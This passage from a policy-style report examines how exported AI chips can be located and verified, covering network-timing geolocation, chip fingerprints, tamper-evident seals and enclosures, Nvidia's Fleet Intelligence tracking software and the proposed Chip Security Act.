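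In both methods, the results also pass through a computer the owner controls. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's own counters.

### Finding rented machines by timing

Alpay and Alpay also tried to locate rented machines using the method described in the previous section. Around each of many public measuring points, they drew a circle showing the farthest away the machine could be. They then tested whether the claimed site and each of a set of decoy cities lay inside all the circles.

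| Machine | Direction of the test | Measuring points used | Smallest circle (radius) | Decoy sites rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented machine in Sofia | Outwards from the machine | 30 | 3,168 km | 9 of 11 |
| B200 | Inwards from public probes | 168 | 79 km | 11 of 11 |
| V100 | Inwards from public probes | 167 | 298 km | 11 of 11 |

The first test could do little more than identify the continent. It rejected cities such as Sydney, Tokyo and New York but accepted Reykjavik as well as Sofia. The count of 11 decoys seems to include Sofia, so the test rejected nine of 10 decoys. Ruling out Iceland required other evidence, such as the Bulgarian company that owned the network address.

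For the other two machines, Alpay and Alpay used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices hosted by volunteers and companies. The B200 didn't answer ordinary pings, so the probes timed replies from an open network port. Of the 169 probes that got a reply, one reported a time that was physically impossible from its registered address, and the software discarded its result. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which on its own shows only that the machine was within 79 kilometres of that probe. The 44-kilometre figure therefore depends on how much the distance limits from the other probes narrow down the area.

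The measurements placed the V100 only to within 270 kilometres of its declared site, because its nearest reliable probe was farther away. The difference would matter near a border. A circle with a radius of 79 kilometres around Bangkok lies entirely inside Thailand, but one with a radius of 298 kilometres includes part of Cambodia.

All of these times are for the computer that answered on the network, which could be a relay for a GPU elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents this, since a relay couldn't produce the right latency map. But they measured the map separately from the timed reply. They combined the two in one certificate protected by a cryptographic hash, which can reveal later changes to the record but can't show that both measurements came from the same place. Timing the map itself wouldn't be much better, because a full map of the B200 takes about 2.5 seconds,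 which leaves nearly as much time for a detour as the race does. The tests show that public probes can locate the B200 very precisely if its operator is honest.

### The H100 prototype

A signed and timed answer avoids this separation, and developers have tried it on the H100. Very little has been published about the results. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary" and successful. Transformer adds that the prototype's landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' software in Google's data centres, which suggests that a verifier could rent landmarks rather than build them. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign document in favour of compulsory location checks, also cites working H100 prototypes.

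None of the three gives a measured answer time or an error rate. The campaign document says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 kilometres). That would require the whole exchange, including the chip's signing time, to finish within 0.8 milliseconds. The best reply in the B200 test was only just that fast, and it involved no signature. Fifty miles is therefore possible near a good landmark, but it would be a poor assumption for a data centre in a region with few landmarks. The prototype is reasonable evidence that an existing H100 can take part in such a check, but not of how the check would perform across thousands of chips or against an owner who wanted to defeat it.

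### Identifying a recovered chip

Fingerprints may be more useful once someone has found the hardware. Suppose customs officers seize a crate of GPUs with missing or false labels. If a chip still starts, the officers should first have it sign a challenge with its device key. Avellar and Grunewald recommend much the same for inspections, using serial numbers as a quick screen and a signed response as confirmation. A fingerprint would be the fallback if the key no longer worked or someone might have copied it.

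Most of the difficulties described above don't arise when the officers run the program on their own computer. The smuggler can't forge the result or replay an old one, and the 2.9-second run time doesn't matter because nobody is measuring a distance. Without the danger of replay, one enrolled seed could be enough. Its eight reference runs would take about 23 seconds per chip before sale, compared with nearly 12 hours to enroll the seeds for five years of daily checks.

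The same check would suit the random return requests that Avellar and Grunewald propose. An owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a chip, chosen by serial number, to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would have to notice if someone had moved the serial number onto a different chip, and checking the fingerprint would help because it is much harder to move than a sticker.

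All this depends on enrolment, because a fingerprint taken after the seizure can be matched only against one recorded earlier. The manufacturer is the natural party to enrol chips, but an owner could also enrol its own on delivery. Tee and Happel have published their code.

The main doubt is whether a chip still matches its record in the register after years of hard use, a journey in a crate and a move to a different server. The size of the register is also a problem, but investigators can often avoid searching all of it. If the crate seems to come from one missing shipment, they only need to compare its contents with the few dozen or few hundred chips in that shipment, which is much closer to the scale of the H200 test. Eight chips found in one server should also match eight that were sold together, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance. A chip that no longer starts can't produce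 a signature or a fingerprint, so investigators would have to rely on any marks left on the hardware.

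## How well seals and enclosures reveal tampering

A seal needs no power, so it can protect a server sitting in a crate. Each seal has a unique identifier, usually a printed number or a random pattern, and should be hard to remove and put back without visible damage. Johnston and Garcia's *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* lists banking, courier services, customs and cargo security among the uses of seals.

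### Applying and checking a seal

When a server builder ships a B300 server in a sealed crate, the person who applies the seal should take it from locked storage, make sure that nobody can open the crate without disturbing the seal, and photograph it in place. The seal's number and the photograph should go to the buyer separately from the crate, because anyone who replaced the seal could also replace a record that travelled with it.

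When the hardware arrives, a clerk compares the seal with the record before opening anything. The clerk has to check the seal's surface and position against the photograph as well as reading the number, because a counterfeit seal can carry the right number. The replica servers in the Super Micro indictment allegedly carried copied serial numbers in the same way.

If something doesn't match, the buyer should keep the server off the network, have each chip sign a challenge, and look inside the case for parts that don't belong there. Many mismatches have innocent causes, such as customs inspections and forklift damage. A site that hasn't decided what to do about a broken seal will probably just sign for the delivery, as will a recycler that receives sealed crates of retired equipment without such a plan.

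### Seals in the laboratory

Roger Johnston led a team that tested seals at Los Alamos and later at Argonne, two US government laboratories. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia studied 94 seal designs, most in widespread use and some electronic, and learned how to defeat every one. The attacks took from three seconds to two hours and averaged four minutes, according to a Los Alamos press release. In most cases the team opened the seal, closed it again and repaired the damage.

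By 2010 the team had results for 244 designs. The median attack took one person 43 seconds, used about $5 in tools and supplies, and had taken 12 minutes to devise. The means were higher (1.4 minutes, $78 and 2.3 hours) because a few designs were much harder to defeat than the rest. More expensive seals were hardly any better. Each extra dollar in price was associated with about a quarter of a second more attack time, and price accounted for only about 1% of the variation in those times.

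These figures give the time and cost of an attack by people who defeated seals for a living, but not how many of the defeated seals a careful inspector would have caught. *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* (Johnston, 2006) concludes that no seal is undefeatable, that none is best for every purpose, and that manufacturers and users greatly overestimate how hard their own seals are to defeat.

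Nobody seems to have repeated the tests on this scale, so the exact times may not apply to seals sold today. A smaller demonstration gives little reason to expect that today's seals are much better. In Vice's *Security Seals Used to Protect Voting Machines Can Be Easily Opened*, a security researcher defeats the plastic ties that counties across Michigan use on ballot bags and voting machines.

### Seals at polling stations

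Elections give some idea of how ordinary staff check seals. In New Jersey, poll workers were supposed to write the number of each voting machine's strap seal on an official report. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, examined dozens of these reports and found that workers had forgotten to about half the time, according to Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008*.

In 2008, after Appel gave a court his report on New Jersey's voting machines, the judge asked the state how it would protect them. The state added three pieces of tape, a wire seal and a screw cap to each machine. Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008* notes that Johnston and Garcia had already described all of these types of seal as easy to defeat. In *Security Seals on Voting Machines*, Appel concluded that the state's use of seals had not been effective, and that a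 seal's value depends on the rules for applying and inspecting it.

Even an expert can struggle to see the damage. Avi Rubin, a computer security researcher, practised on the tape used in another election. He reports in Princeton CITP's *Unpeeling the mystique of tamper-indicating seals* that with great effort he could tell a lifted seal from an untouched one, but he didn't see election judges taking that much care. Appel (2011) argues in *Why seals can't secure elections* that witnesses would need training on the particular seals in use, which would mean making the inspection rules public.

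A calculation shows why better seals did so little for New Jersey. Suppose an attack leaves a visible trace 80% of the time, the record needed for comparison exists half the time, and an inspector who has the record notices the trace half the time. The chance of detection is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. A seal that always showed a trace would raise it only to 25%, while keeping every record would raise it to 40% with the old seal. Only the figure for missing records comes from New Jersey, and the other two are assumptions. A company that buys expensive seals for its server crates could easily make the same mistake.

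### Nuclear seals and cameras

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has sealed nuclear material and equipment for decades. Its traditional metal seal has a unique pattern of marks on the inside, which the agency records before use. An inspector later removes the seal and sends it to headquarters for comparison with that record. The agency also uses fibre-optic seals, which inspectors can check on site, and electronic seals that log the time of every opening. Cameras in tamper-indicating housings often watch the same places, so an intruder would have to get past both the seal and the camera.

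If a seal is broken or a camera fails, inspectors can measure nuclear material again to check whether any is missing. Rechecking works less well for AI hardware. Having each chip sign a challenge can establish that all the chips are still there, but not that nobody has copied the model weights or keys. After an unexplained opening of the enclosure, the owner would have to replace any keys that someone could have read.

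In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest adapting nuclear seals and cameras for AI data centres, most of which already have cameras. They acknowledge that people can apparently break some Cold War seals, but expect it would be difficult to do so undetected on a large share of a data centre's chips.

Random inspection gives this argument some force. Suppose an operator secretly opens 100 of its 10,000 sealed servers. Inspectors check 300 servers at random and notice the tampering in half of the opened ones they see. The probability that they find at least one is

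1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)³⁰⁰ = 0.78

The probability of detecting tampering is above 99.9% if the operator opens 500 servers, but only 1.5% if it opens one. Mediocre seals may therefore be good enough for an agreement that limits how much computing a country does, since cheating on a useful scale would take many chips. They protect model weights poorly, because a thief may need to open only one server.

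*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes linking tamper-evident cameras and logs of who entered the building to attestation from the chips, so that an outside auditor could check the building and the software together. Many of the parts exist, but Aarne argues that they need further research and precise standards before anyone could write them into a law or treaty.

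### Enclosures that erase their secrets

An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until someone inspects it, which gives an intruder time to remove the evidence. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006), in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, proposed "anti-evidence" seals instead. Such a seal stores a secret number, which proves that nobody has opened it, and erases the number when someone does. To hide the tampering, an intruder would have to recreate the number without knowing it, which is much harder than repairing a scratch.

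Cryptographic hardware uses the same idea. In *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, Immler, Obermaier and colleagues describe an IBM module wrapped in a flexible sheet with four layers of fine conductive tracks. On the most sensitive layer, the tracks are at most 0.3 millimetres apart. A circuit inside the module continuously measures the tracks' resistance. If a drill cuts a track, the module erases its keys.

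The circuit needs battery power from the moment it leaves the factory, and heat or vibration in transit can set it off falsely. Manufacturers therefore tend to send these devices by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs. The IBM module is specified to operate only between 10 and 35°C. If its battery runs down in storage, the module loses its keys, and the owner can no longer be sure that nobody has opened it.

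FIPS 140-3, the current US government standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, has four levels of physical security.

| Level | What the device must have |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components, with no particular protection against tampering |
| 2 | Coatings, seals or pick-resistant locks that leave evidence of an attempt to get in |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating; erasure of unprotected secrets when someone opens a cover or door; testing for, or protection against, abnormal temperature and voltage |
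| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, with immediate erasure; active protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, and against deliberately induced faults |

Level 2 is close to an ordinary seal, and level 4 requires something like the IBM wrapping. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices for sale at level 4, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although researchers broke an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures.

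Most of these devices are small, but HashiCorp's *Private Machines*, a listing on a partner's website, advertises a complete server certified to level 4 of the earlier FIPS 140-2. Vendors can evidently enclose a whole computer, but it is less clear whether they could enclose eight AI chips, because of the heat the chips produce.

### Covers that generate the key

Immler and colleagues tried to eliminate the need for a battery. Their cover contains a mesh of electrodes, and small variations in manufacturing give each cover a slightly different pattern of capacitance, the ability to store electric charge. When the device starts, it checks the mesh for cuts and short circuits, then measures the pattern and uses it to calculate the key that decrypts everything else. A hole changes the pattern, so the device can no longer produce the key. Since the key doesn't exist while the power is off, it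 needs no protection during shipping. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, 2022) describes a cover of this kind with 32 electrodes, whose 256 capacitances yield 128 differences used to derive the key.

Temperature and electrical noise also affect the measurements, and the device has to correct for them or it would lock out its owner when the temperature changed. But if it corrects too much, it will also cancel out the change caused by a small hole. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* calls this choice between correcting too little and too much a dilemma. Designers usually aim to detect holes at least 0.3 millimetres wide.

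Immler and colleagues made 115 covers with ordinary flexible circuit-board technology and tested the design against sample attacks and environmental changes. Making that many covers is good evidence that a factory could produce them, but a few sample attacks can't establish a detection rate. Each cover was 14 centimetres square, large enough for a circuit board but not a server.

Generating the key can also take seconds, so Petrie and Aarne would add sensors that respond within milliseconds once the machine is running. They also point out that for tampering to disable an AI chip permanently, the key would have to protect something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. Even then, they warn, if one employee of the manufacturer leaked a readable copy of it, that copy could be used to restore every chip of that model.

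### Listening for a needle inside the case

Radio can cover a larger space. One antenna inside a metal case transmits, another receives, and the signal bounces off everything in between. If someone inserts an object, the received signal changes. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat and colleagues (2021) tested this for 10 days on a running Dell server while a robot repeatedly lowered a 1-millimetre-thick metal needle through holes in the lid. They raised and lowered the server's workload every few hours to change its temperature. Before the attacks began, the software took 300 measurements and discarded the 30% of frequencies at which the signal varied most.

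With a laboratory instrument, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions without a false alarm. With radio chips that cost less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108. Staat and colleagues chose the 117 positions from the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The needle could enter at 170 positions, so the laboratory instrument may have protected only about two-thirds of them. More antennas might cover the rest. The test used only metal needles and didn't include the cold, humidity and shocks of shipping.

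There were no false alarms because Staat and colleagues set the alarm threshold just high enough that no measurement of the untouched server would exceed it. That is a fair way to compare detection rates, but it can't show how often the alarm would go off by mistake in the following year.

The system also used about 7 gigahertz of radio spectrum, which regulators might not allow. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) tested a much narrower 20-megahertz signal in a desktop computer, using a thinner needle at 250 positions. They added a panel of 64 small reflectors that software can switch to change how the signal bounces around the case. The results below show how much a single cooling fan interfered with detection.

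| Reflector settings | Fan | Alarm threshold | False alarms | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Set with fan off | 0% | 23.8% |
| Random | On | Set with fan off | 83.4% | 6.9% |
| Random | On | Raised to allow for fan | 0% | 77.0% |
| Tuned to ignore fan | On | Set with fan off | 2.4% | 20.0% |
| Tuned to ignore fan | On | Reset with fan on | 0% | 22.8% |

Tuning the reflectors helped. However, the false-alarm rates are per measurement, so a system that checked once a second at 2.4% would raise a false alarm about every 42 seconds. Even the best setting without false alarms missed more than a fifth of the needles, while the full 7-gigahertz signal detected the needle at all 250 positions. An air-cooled AI server has several powerful fans, and nobody seems to have published a test of radio sensing inside such a server.

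### An enclosure for AI chips

AI servers need physical protection partly because attestation depends on it. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham broke Intel's and AMD's most advanced server protections with a hardware module that cost less than €50, according to KU Leuven. Those protections are supposed to keep data secret even from the company that runs the server.

The most detailed public design for AI hardware is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. In this design, a guarantee processor monitors an AI chip and checks its activity against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. In one version, all data going in and out of the chip passes through the guarantee processor. A developer could then prove, without revealing the model, how much computing a training run had used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible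 AI Development* (2025) describes this use, among others.

Heat is the main obstacle to using existing enclosures. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so eight can produce nearly 10 kilowatts, and a sealed box of mesh and resin would trap that heat. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure, with radio sensing to detect changes in the foam. For liquid cooling, pipes could pass through the wall, or a closed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop at the boundary. Petrie and Aarne give no test results for these proposals.

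The designer also has to decide how much to enclose. A boundary around a single chip leaves an attacker little room to work, but it requires close cooperation from the manufacturer. A box around a whole tray or rack would be quicker to develop because it needs less adaptation to each chip model. However, one breach exposes every chip inside, and technicians will need to open a bigger box more often for repairs.

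At the National Center for Supercomputing Applications' replacement rate of 0.45% of GPUs a year, an enclosure with eight GPUs would have a 3.5% chance of needing a GPU replaced in a given year. For a rack of 72, the chance would be 28% in one year and 80% over five, even without counting failed fans, pumps and power supplies. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that nobody has to open the enclosure. If failures are independent and the network inside can route around a dead chip, about five spare GPUs would give a rack a 99% chance of going five years without being opened to replace a GPU. At Morgan Stanley's estimate of $55,000 each, the spares would add $275,000 to the price of a $7.8 million rack.

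Much of this is still only proposed. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne estimated that a complete flexHEG would cost $10 million to $100 million to develop and should be ready by 2027. They estimated that adapting existing tamper-evident methods would take only 2 to 10 person-years. A start-up called TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, and jonathan h says in a job advertisement that they stop even nanometre-scale changes to chips. The advertisement gives no test results, and none of the published experiments comes close to that precision. In April 2026 *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* still listed TamperSec's enclosure and flexHEG among proposed solutions.

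Proposed security rules call for more than current products offer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft published in May, calls for AI chips that protect model weights even under physical attack. It also calls for shielded racks to contain stray signals and double-door entrances to stop people from following staff inside, but neither would show whether an authorized technician had opened a server.

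### When the alarm is wrong

To protect data, a flexHEG enclosure that detected tampering would erase its keys and stop sending a regular "all OK" signal, so that the owner or an inspector knew to investigate. To stop an operator from removing the guarantee processor and continuing to use the AI chip, the enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne suggest sending a damaging voltage through the chip, triggering one-way switches built into it, or burning it with a small reactive charge. For agreements that only require proof of past use, they think tamper evidence would be enough.

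The cost of a false alarm depends heavily on which of these responses it triggers. At the American price, destroying an eight-chip server costs about $550,000. If the enclosure only locks the server until someone inspects it, the owner loses about $1,100 a day in rent at the B200 rate. An owner could therefore tolerate about 500 false lockouts for each false destruction, if an inspector came within a day. The cost of erasing the keys falls in between, because the server might have to go back to the manufacturer for new ones.

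In a data centre with 12,500 such servers, or 100,000 chips, one false alarm per enclosure per century would still mean 125 false alarms a year. If each one triggered a destructive response, the losses would be $69 million a year, or 5% of the original purchase price over five years. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would accept an extra cost of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, and 5% if regulations required it. False alarms at this rate would therefore use up even the 5% allowance, before counting the cost of the enclosures.

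Showing that an enclosure is that reliable would take about 300 server-years of operation without a false alarm, such as 300 servers running for a year. The longest radio test lasted 10 days on one server. A manufacturer could run the longer trial fairly cheaply by connecting the alarm to a log instead of a destructive charge.

Deliberate false alarms are a separate danger. If the tamper response destroys the chips, a saboteur could wreck a data centre by jamming the radio sensors, without opening any cases. Staat and colleagues argue that an attacker gains nothing by jamming the sensor because this triggers the response, which is true of a thief who wants the data but not of a saboteur.

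Technicians must be able to switch the alarm off for routine repairs, but anyone who can do that can also open the server unnoticed. Petrie and Aarne recommend strict rules for maintenance access so that nobody can pass off tampering as a repair. For example, two technicians from different organisations could open the enclosure on camera, record the serial number of every part they replace, have the remaining chips sign a challenge, and apply a new seal before they leave. Technicians at a site with 100,000 GPUs would have to do this more than once a day.

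## Tracking systems in use and the dispute over requiring them

Secure enclosures for AI servers are still mostly proposals, but Nvidia's tracking software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The software, Fleet Intelligence, began in December 2025 as an optional maintenance tool. A year later, Nvidia was requiring some foreign customers to install it, and Congress was close to mandating some form of tracking for exported AI chips.

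### What Fleet Intelligence collects

The owner of a server installs a small program, called the agent, on the machine's ordinary operating system. The agent reads the server's temperature, power use, workload and hardware errors and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The owner can see every enrolled server on one dashboard. Most of the features would help a maintenance team. Nvidia (2026) describes the agent as read-only and has published its source code so that customers can check what it sends.

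The inventory report is the part that matters for tracking. According to Nvidia's developer documentation page *Get inventory report*, the report can include each server's GPU serial numbers, its network addresses, its driver and firmware versions, the dates the owner enrolled and removed it, and its location by city, country, latitude and longitude.

Only some of this information comes with proof. Once a day, or whenever the owner asks, the agent collects measurements of firmware and configuration that each GPU has signed. As Nvidia explained when it released the service in May 2026, a separate attestation service compares these measurements with reference values recorded when the firmware was built, and returns a pass or a fail. Each result also includes a fresh challenge number.

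The documentation lists the chip's identity, model and firmware as signed evidence, but not its location, and doesn't explain how the service determines the location. In December 2025 an Nvidia official said the software would estimate it from communication delays with Nvidia's own servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. If the service times the chip's signed answer, this is the method described earlier, with the same limits. If it only looks up the public network address of the chip's server in a database, an owner could change the apparent location by sending the traffic through a computer in another country. Nvidia hasn't said which method it will use in audits, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out.

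Fleet Intelligence accepts GPUs as old as the A100, but attestation works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For an H100 or H200, the inventory contains whatever the agent reports. The owner fully controls the computer the agent runs on and could rewrite the published code to report GPUs that are somewhere else. Judging by the H100 prototype, this limitation may be mostly in the software, but it leaves a large gap for now because older chips stay in service for so long.

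### Who sees the results

The owner sees everything on the dashboard, but it is less clear what Nvidia sees. Although Nvidia runs the servers that hold the data, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the company doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, a Chinese-language news report, likewise says that the software lets operators produce evidence for audits and doesn't on its own send Nvidia data for catching smugglers. Presumably, contracts and permissions restrict Nvidia's access more than technology does.

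An export official would normally get the inventory as a spreadsheet, which the owner downloads with Nvidia's digital signature. Anyone can check the signature with free software. According to Nvidia's *Reports*, a valid signature proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. It can't prove that the entries were correct, so a wrong location in Nvidia's database will also appear in the signed file.

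The file may also be incomplete, because the owner can limit it to a certain period or "compute zone" before downloading it. A compute zone is a label for a group of servers at one site, and the owner chooses it when enrolling the server, as Nvidia's *Inventory* explains. An owner who wanted to hide 50 servers could put them in a separate zone and hand over a genuine signed report on the other zones. An auditor should therefore ask for an unfiltered report and preferably watch the owner generate it.

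### When a machine leaves the fleet

An owner can stop the agent with one command. The dashboard then shows the server as offline, with the time of its last contact. Another command, "unenroll", deletes the server's credentials and the address of Nvidia's service, after which the server reports nothing until someone enrols it again. Nvidia's *Usage* recommends this command for decommissioning a machine.

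The owner can also remove the server from the inventory. Since version 1.7 the service has been able to do this automatically once a machine has been offline for a chosen period, though the feature is off by default. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes say the service keeps an audit trail of these removals and still lists the machines in inventory reports. An inspector can use this record to ask for the sales contract or recycling receipt matching each removal date.

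However, the records may not last long enough. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, and customers can change that period, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. US export regulations generally require companies to keep their records for five years, and an AI chip may work for nine. If an owner removed a server in January 2027, the entry could be gone when an inspector asked about it in 2028, unless someone had saved a signed report. A monthly signed report, kept by someone other than the owner, would deal with this cheaply.

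The release notes also list some ordinary software faults that matter more in a register meant to serve as evidence. One version showed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs. Another let users select and delete machines whose rows were blank, so they couldn't tell which ones they were deleting. Nvidia has fixed both faults.

### From an option to a condition of supply

When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, it stressed that customers would choose whether to install it, and that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware, kill switches (which would let somebody disable a chip remotely) or backdoors (hidden ways into a system). Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that an optional service was unlikely to do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to take part.

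Nvidia has since made enrolment harder to decline. In early November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in South-East Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, so companies have a strong incentive to enrol. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), it wasn't clear whether existing partners would also have to enrol.

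On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. They will have to use Fleet Intelligence to show the Bureau of Industry and Security which GPUs they have and where. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. It hasn't disclosed how it will carry out the inspections or what will happen to a company that fails one, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid adds that Nvidia gave no timetable.

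The threat of losing supply should work on a neocloud that hopes to buy the next generation of chips, but much less well on a shell company that places one large order and disappears. The rule also covers only neoclouds, so a diverter could pose as a university or a manufacturer that wants servers for its own use.

The system now covers 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia itself operates several times that number, and one very large data centre can hold as many. Exame reports that, according to US prosecutors, an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At the American price of a B300 server in spring 2026, that would be about 4,500 servers, or 36,000 GPUs. This is only a rough guide, because the actual servers were different models at different prices, but it suggests that one suspect buyer may have had a third as many GPUs as the whole system covers.

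### Google's own chips

In May 2025 Reuters reported that Google also tracks the location of its in-house AI chips, and of others in its data centres, for security purposes, citing two people with direct knowledge of the company's operations.

This is reasonable evidence that a company can routinely keep track of a very large number of AI chips. But Google mostly checks chips that it owns, in buildings and on networks that it controls, and its data-centre managers have no reason to deceive it. A chip exporter has to check hardware that belongs to someone else, who may be lying, and Google's experience is only weak evidence of how often such a lie would succeed.

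### What enrolment proves

The value of a tracking system depends heavily on what a diverter does with the server. The table lists the main possibilities for a server that should be running Fleet Intelligence.

| What happens to the server | What the inventory shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| It runs at the approved site | A location and, on newer chips, a verified identity | Who is using it over the internet |
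| The buyer never enrols it | Nothing | Where it is and whether anyone has switched it on |
| Someone switches it off or stops the agent | Offline, with the time of last contact | Whether it is broken, in storage or in another country |
| The owner removes it from the fleet | A removal date | Who has it now |
| Someone moves it abroad and leaves the agent running | A new location, if nobody has disguised it | Whether a normal-looking location is true |

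Only a careless smuggler would end up in the last row. The second row is the most worrying, because the dashboard looks the same whether a chip is missing or never existed. If a neocloud buys 1,000 servers, diverts 100 before installing them and enrols the other 900, all 900 will report every day from the right city with verified identities, and the dashboard will show no sign of the missing 100.

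Only a comparison with the sales records would reveal the missing 100. To make it, Nvidia would need the serial numbers of all the servers the neocloud bought, including those bought through resellers. Knowing what share of each customer's GPUs was enrolled would also help. A customer with only 90% enrolled three months after delivery would need to account for the other 10%, but the total of 100,000 doesn't show whether any such customer exists.

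Nvidia's documentation and announcements give no error rate for the reported locations and mention no diversion that the service has detected. These omissions are only weak evidence against the service, because a company might keep quiet about a detected diversion during an investigation, and the requirement for neoclouds is only days old. For now, though, the case for compulsory tracking rests on reasoning about how the systems should work, not on a record of detected diversions.

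### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make tracking a legal requirement. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored it in the House of Representatives. As introduced in May 2025, the bill covered advanced AI chips already subject to export controls and the computers that contain them. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that each product have a means of location verification before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. The mechanism had to be feasible when the law took effect.

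The 2025 bill would also require anyone licensed to export such a chip to tell the bureau promptly after obtaining credible information that it was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering. Tampering included any attempt to disable or spoof the location check. An exporter that learned of a fake location would therefore have to report it even if the chip seemed to be where it should be.

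The bill didn't require a kill switch, and location verification doesn't need one, because a chip can sign a challenge without giving anyone the power to turn it off. But the bill told the department to study whether further security mechanisms were needed and allowed it to require them later, so opponents had some reason to ask how far the requirements would go.

The later version seems to be more flexible about methods. Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December 2026 that it would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. Most of the bill's practical effect will depend on what the Commerce Department accepts as inventory monitoring. Fleet Intelligence is already a form of it, so if the department accepted that tool as it stands, Nvidia would have little new to build and the law would mostly extend the tool to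 more customers. The department could instead insist on signed answers with verified timing, which would be a much stricter rule.

Congress plans to pass the measure as part of the annual defence bill. The Senate's version already included it in November, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promised to work to keep the chip provisions in the final text, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had not endorsed the provisions at that point. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include them. Eastland's sources said that the bills had changed very little in the negotiations and that the leaders expected to release the whole package within days. Both chambers still have to pass it, and the president has to sign it. Congress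 has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one will probably pass too. If the president signed it at the end of December and the original deadline survived, the tracking requirement would be due around the end of June 2027.

### Would it catch smugglers?

Supporters of the Act argue that the government relies too much on paperwork and the word of companies that profit from sales, when it could get signed responses from the chips. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who supports the bill, told reporters that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". A law would also apply equally to all manufacturers. If only Nvidia required tracking, customers who disliked it could buy from a competitor such as AMD, and Nvidia could drop the requirement once political attention moved elsewhere.

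The best reply to supporters of a tracking requirement is that a smuggler won't install the software. A law can require a manufacturer to supply a tracking mechanism, but someone in another country still has to connect the server and keep it connected. Supporters can answer, as Tao Burga does, that a chip's failure to report is informative, but this is true only if most honest owners' chips do report. If half of all exported chips never enrolled, one that failed to report would hardly stand out.

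Officials would also need a way to respond when chips stop reporting. A supplier can refuse to sell more chips to a customer whose servers have disappeared, which could work well on large buyers. The proposals for chips that stop working unless they pass regular checks would go further, but they would also shut down some honest customers. The bill's original location requirement, which falls between these approaches, would give officials more information about missing chips, but they would have to recover the chips or punish the buyer by other means.

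Officials also can't tell from a chip's location, however precise, who is renting it over the internet. To enforce the November 2026 rule on remote access, they need to know who a cloud company's customers are.

### Feasibility and cost

According to Eastland, Nvidia and other companies in an industry group have argued that tracking chips is untested and might not be technically feasible. This objection has considerable merit. Developers have published almost nothing about the accuracy of the H100 prototype, and the largest test of a fingerprint for identical AI chips used only 24. A 180-day deadline would leave little time for a proper trial. An error could cut off an honest customer's access to chips, and customers who feared this might choose suppliers outside American control.

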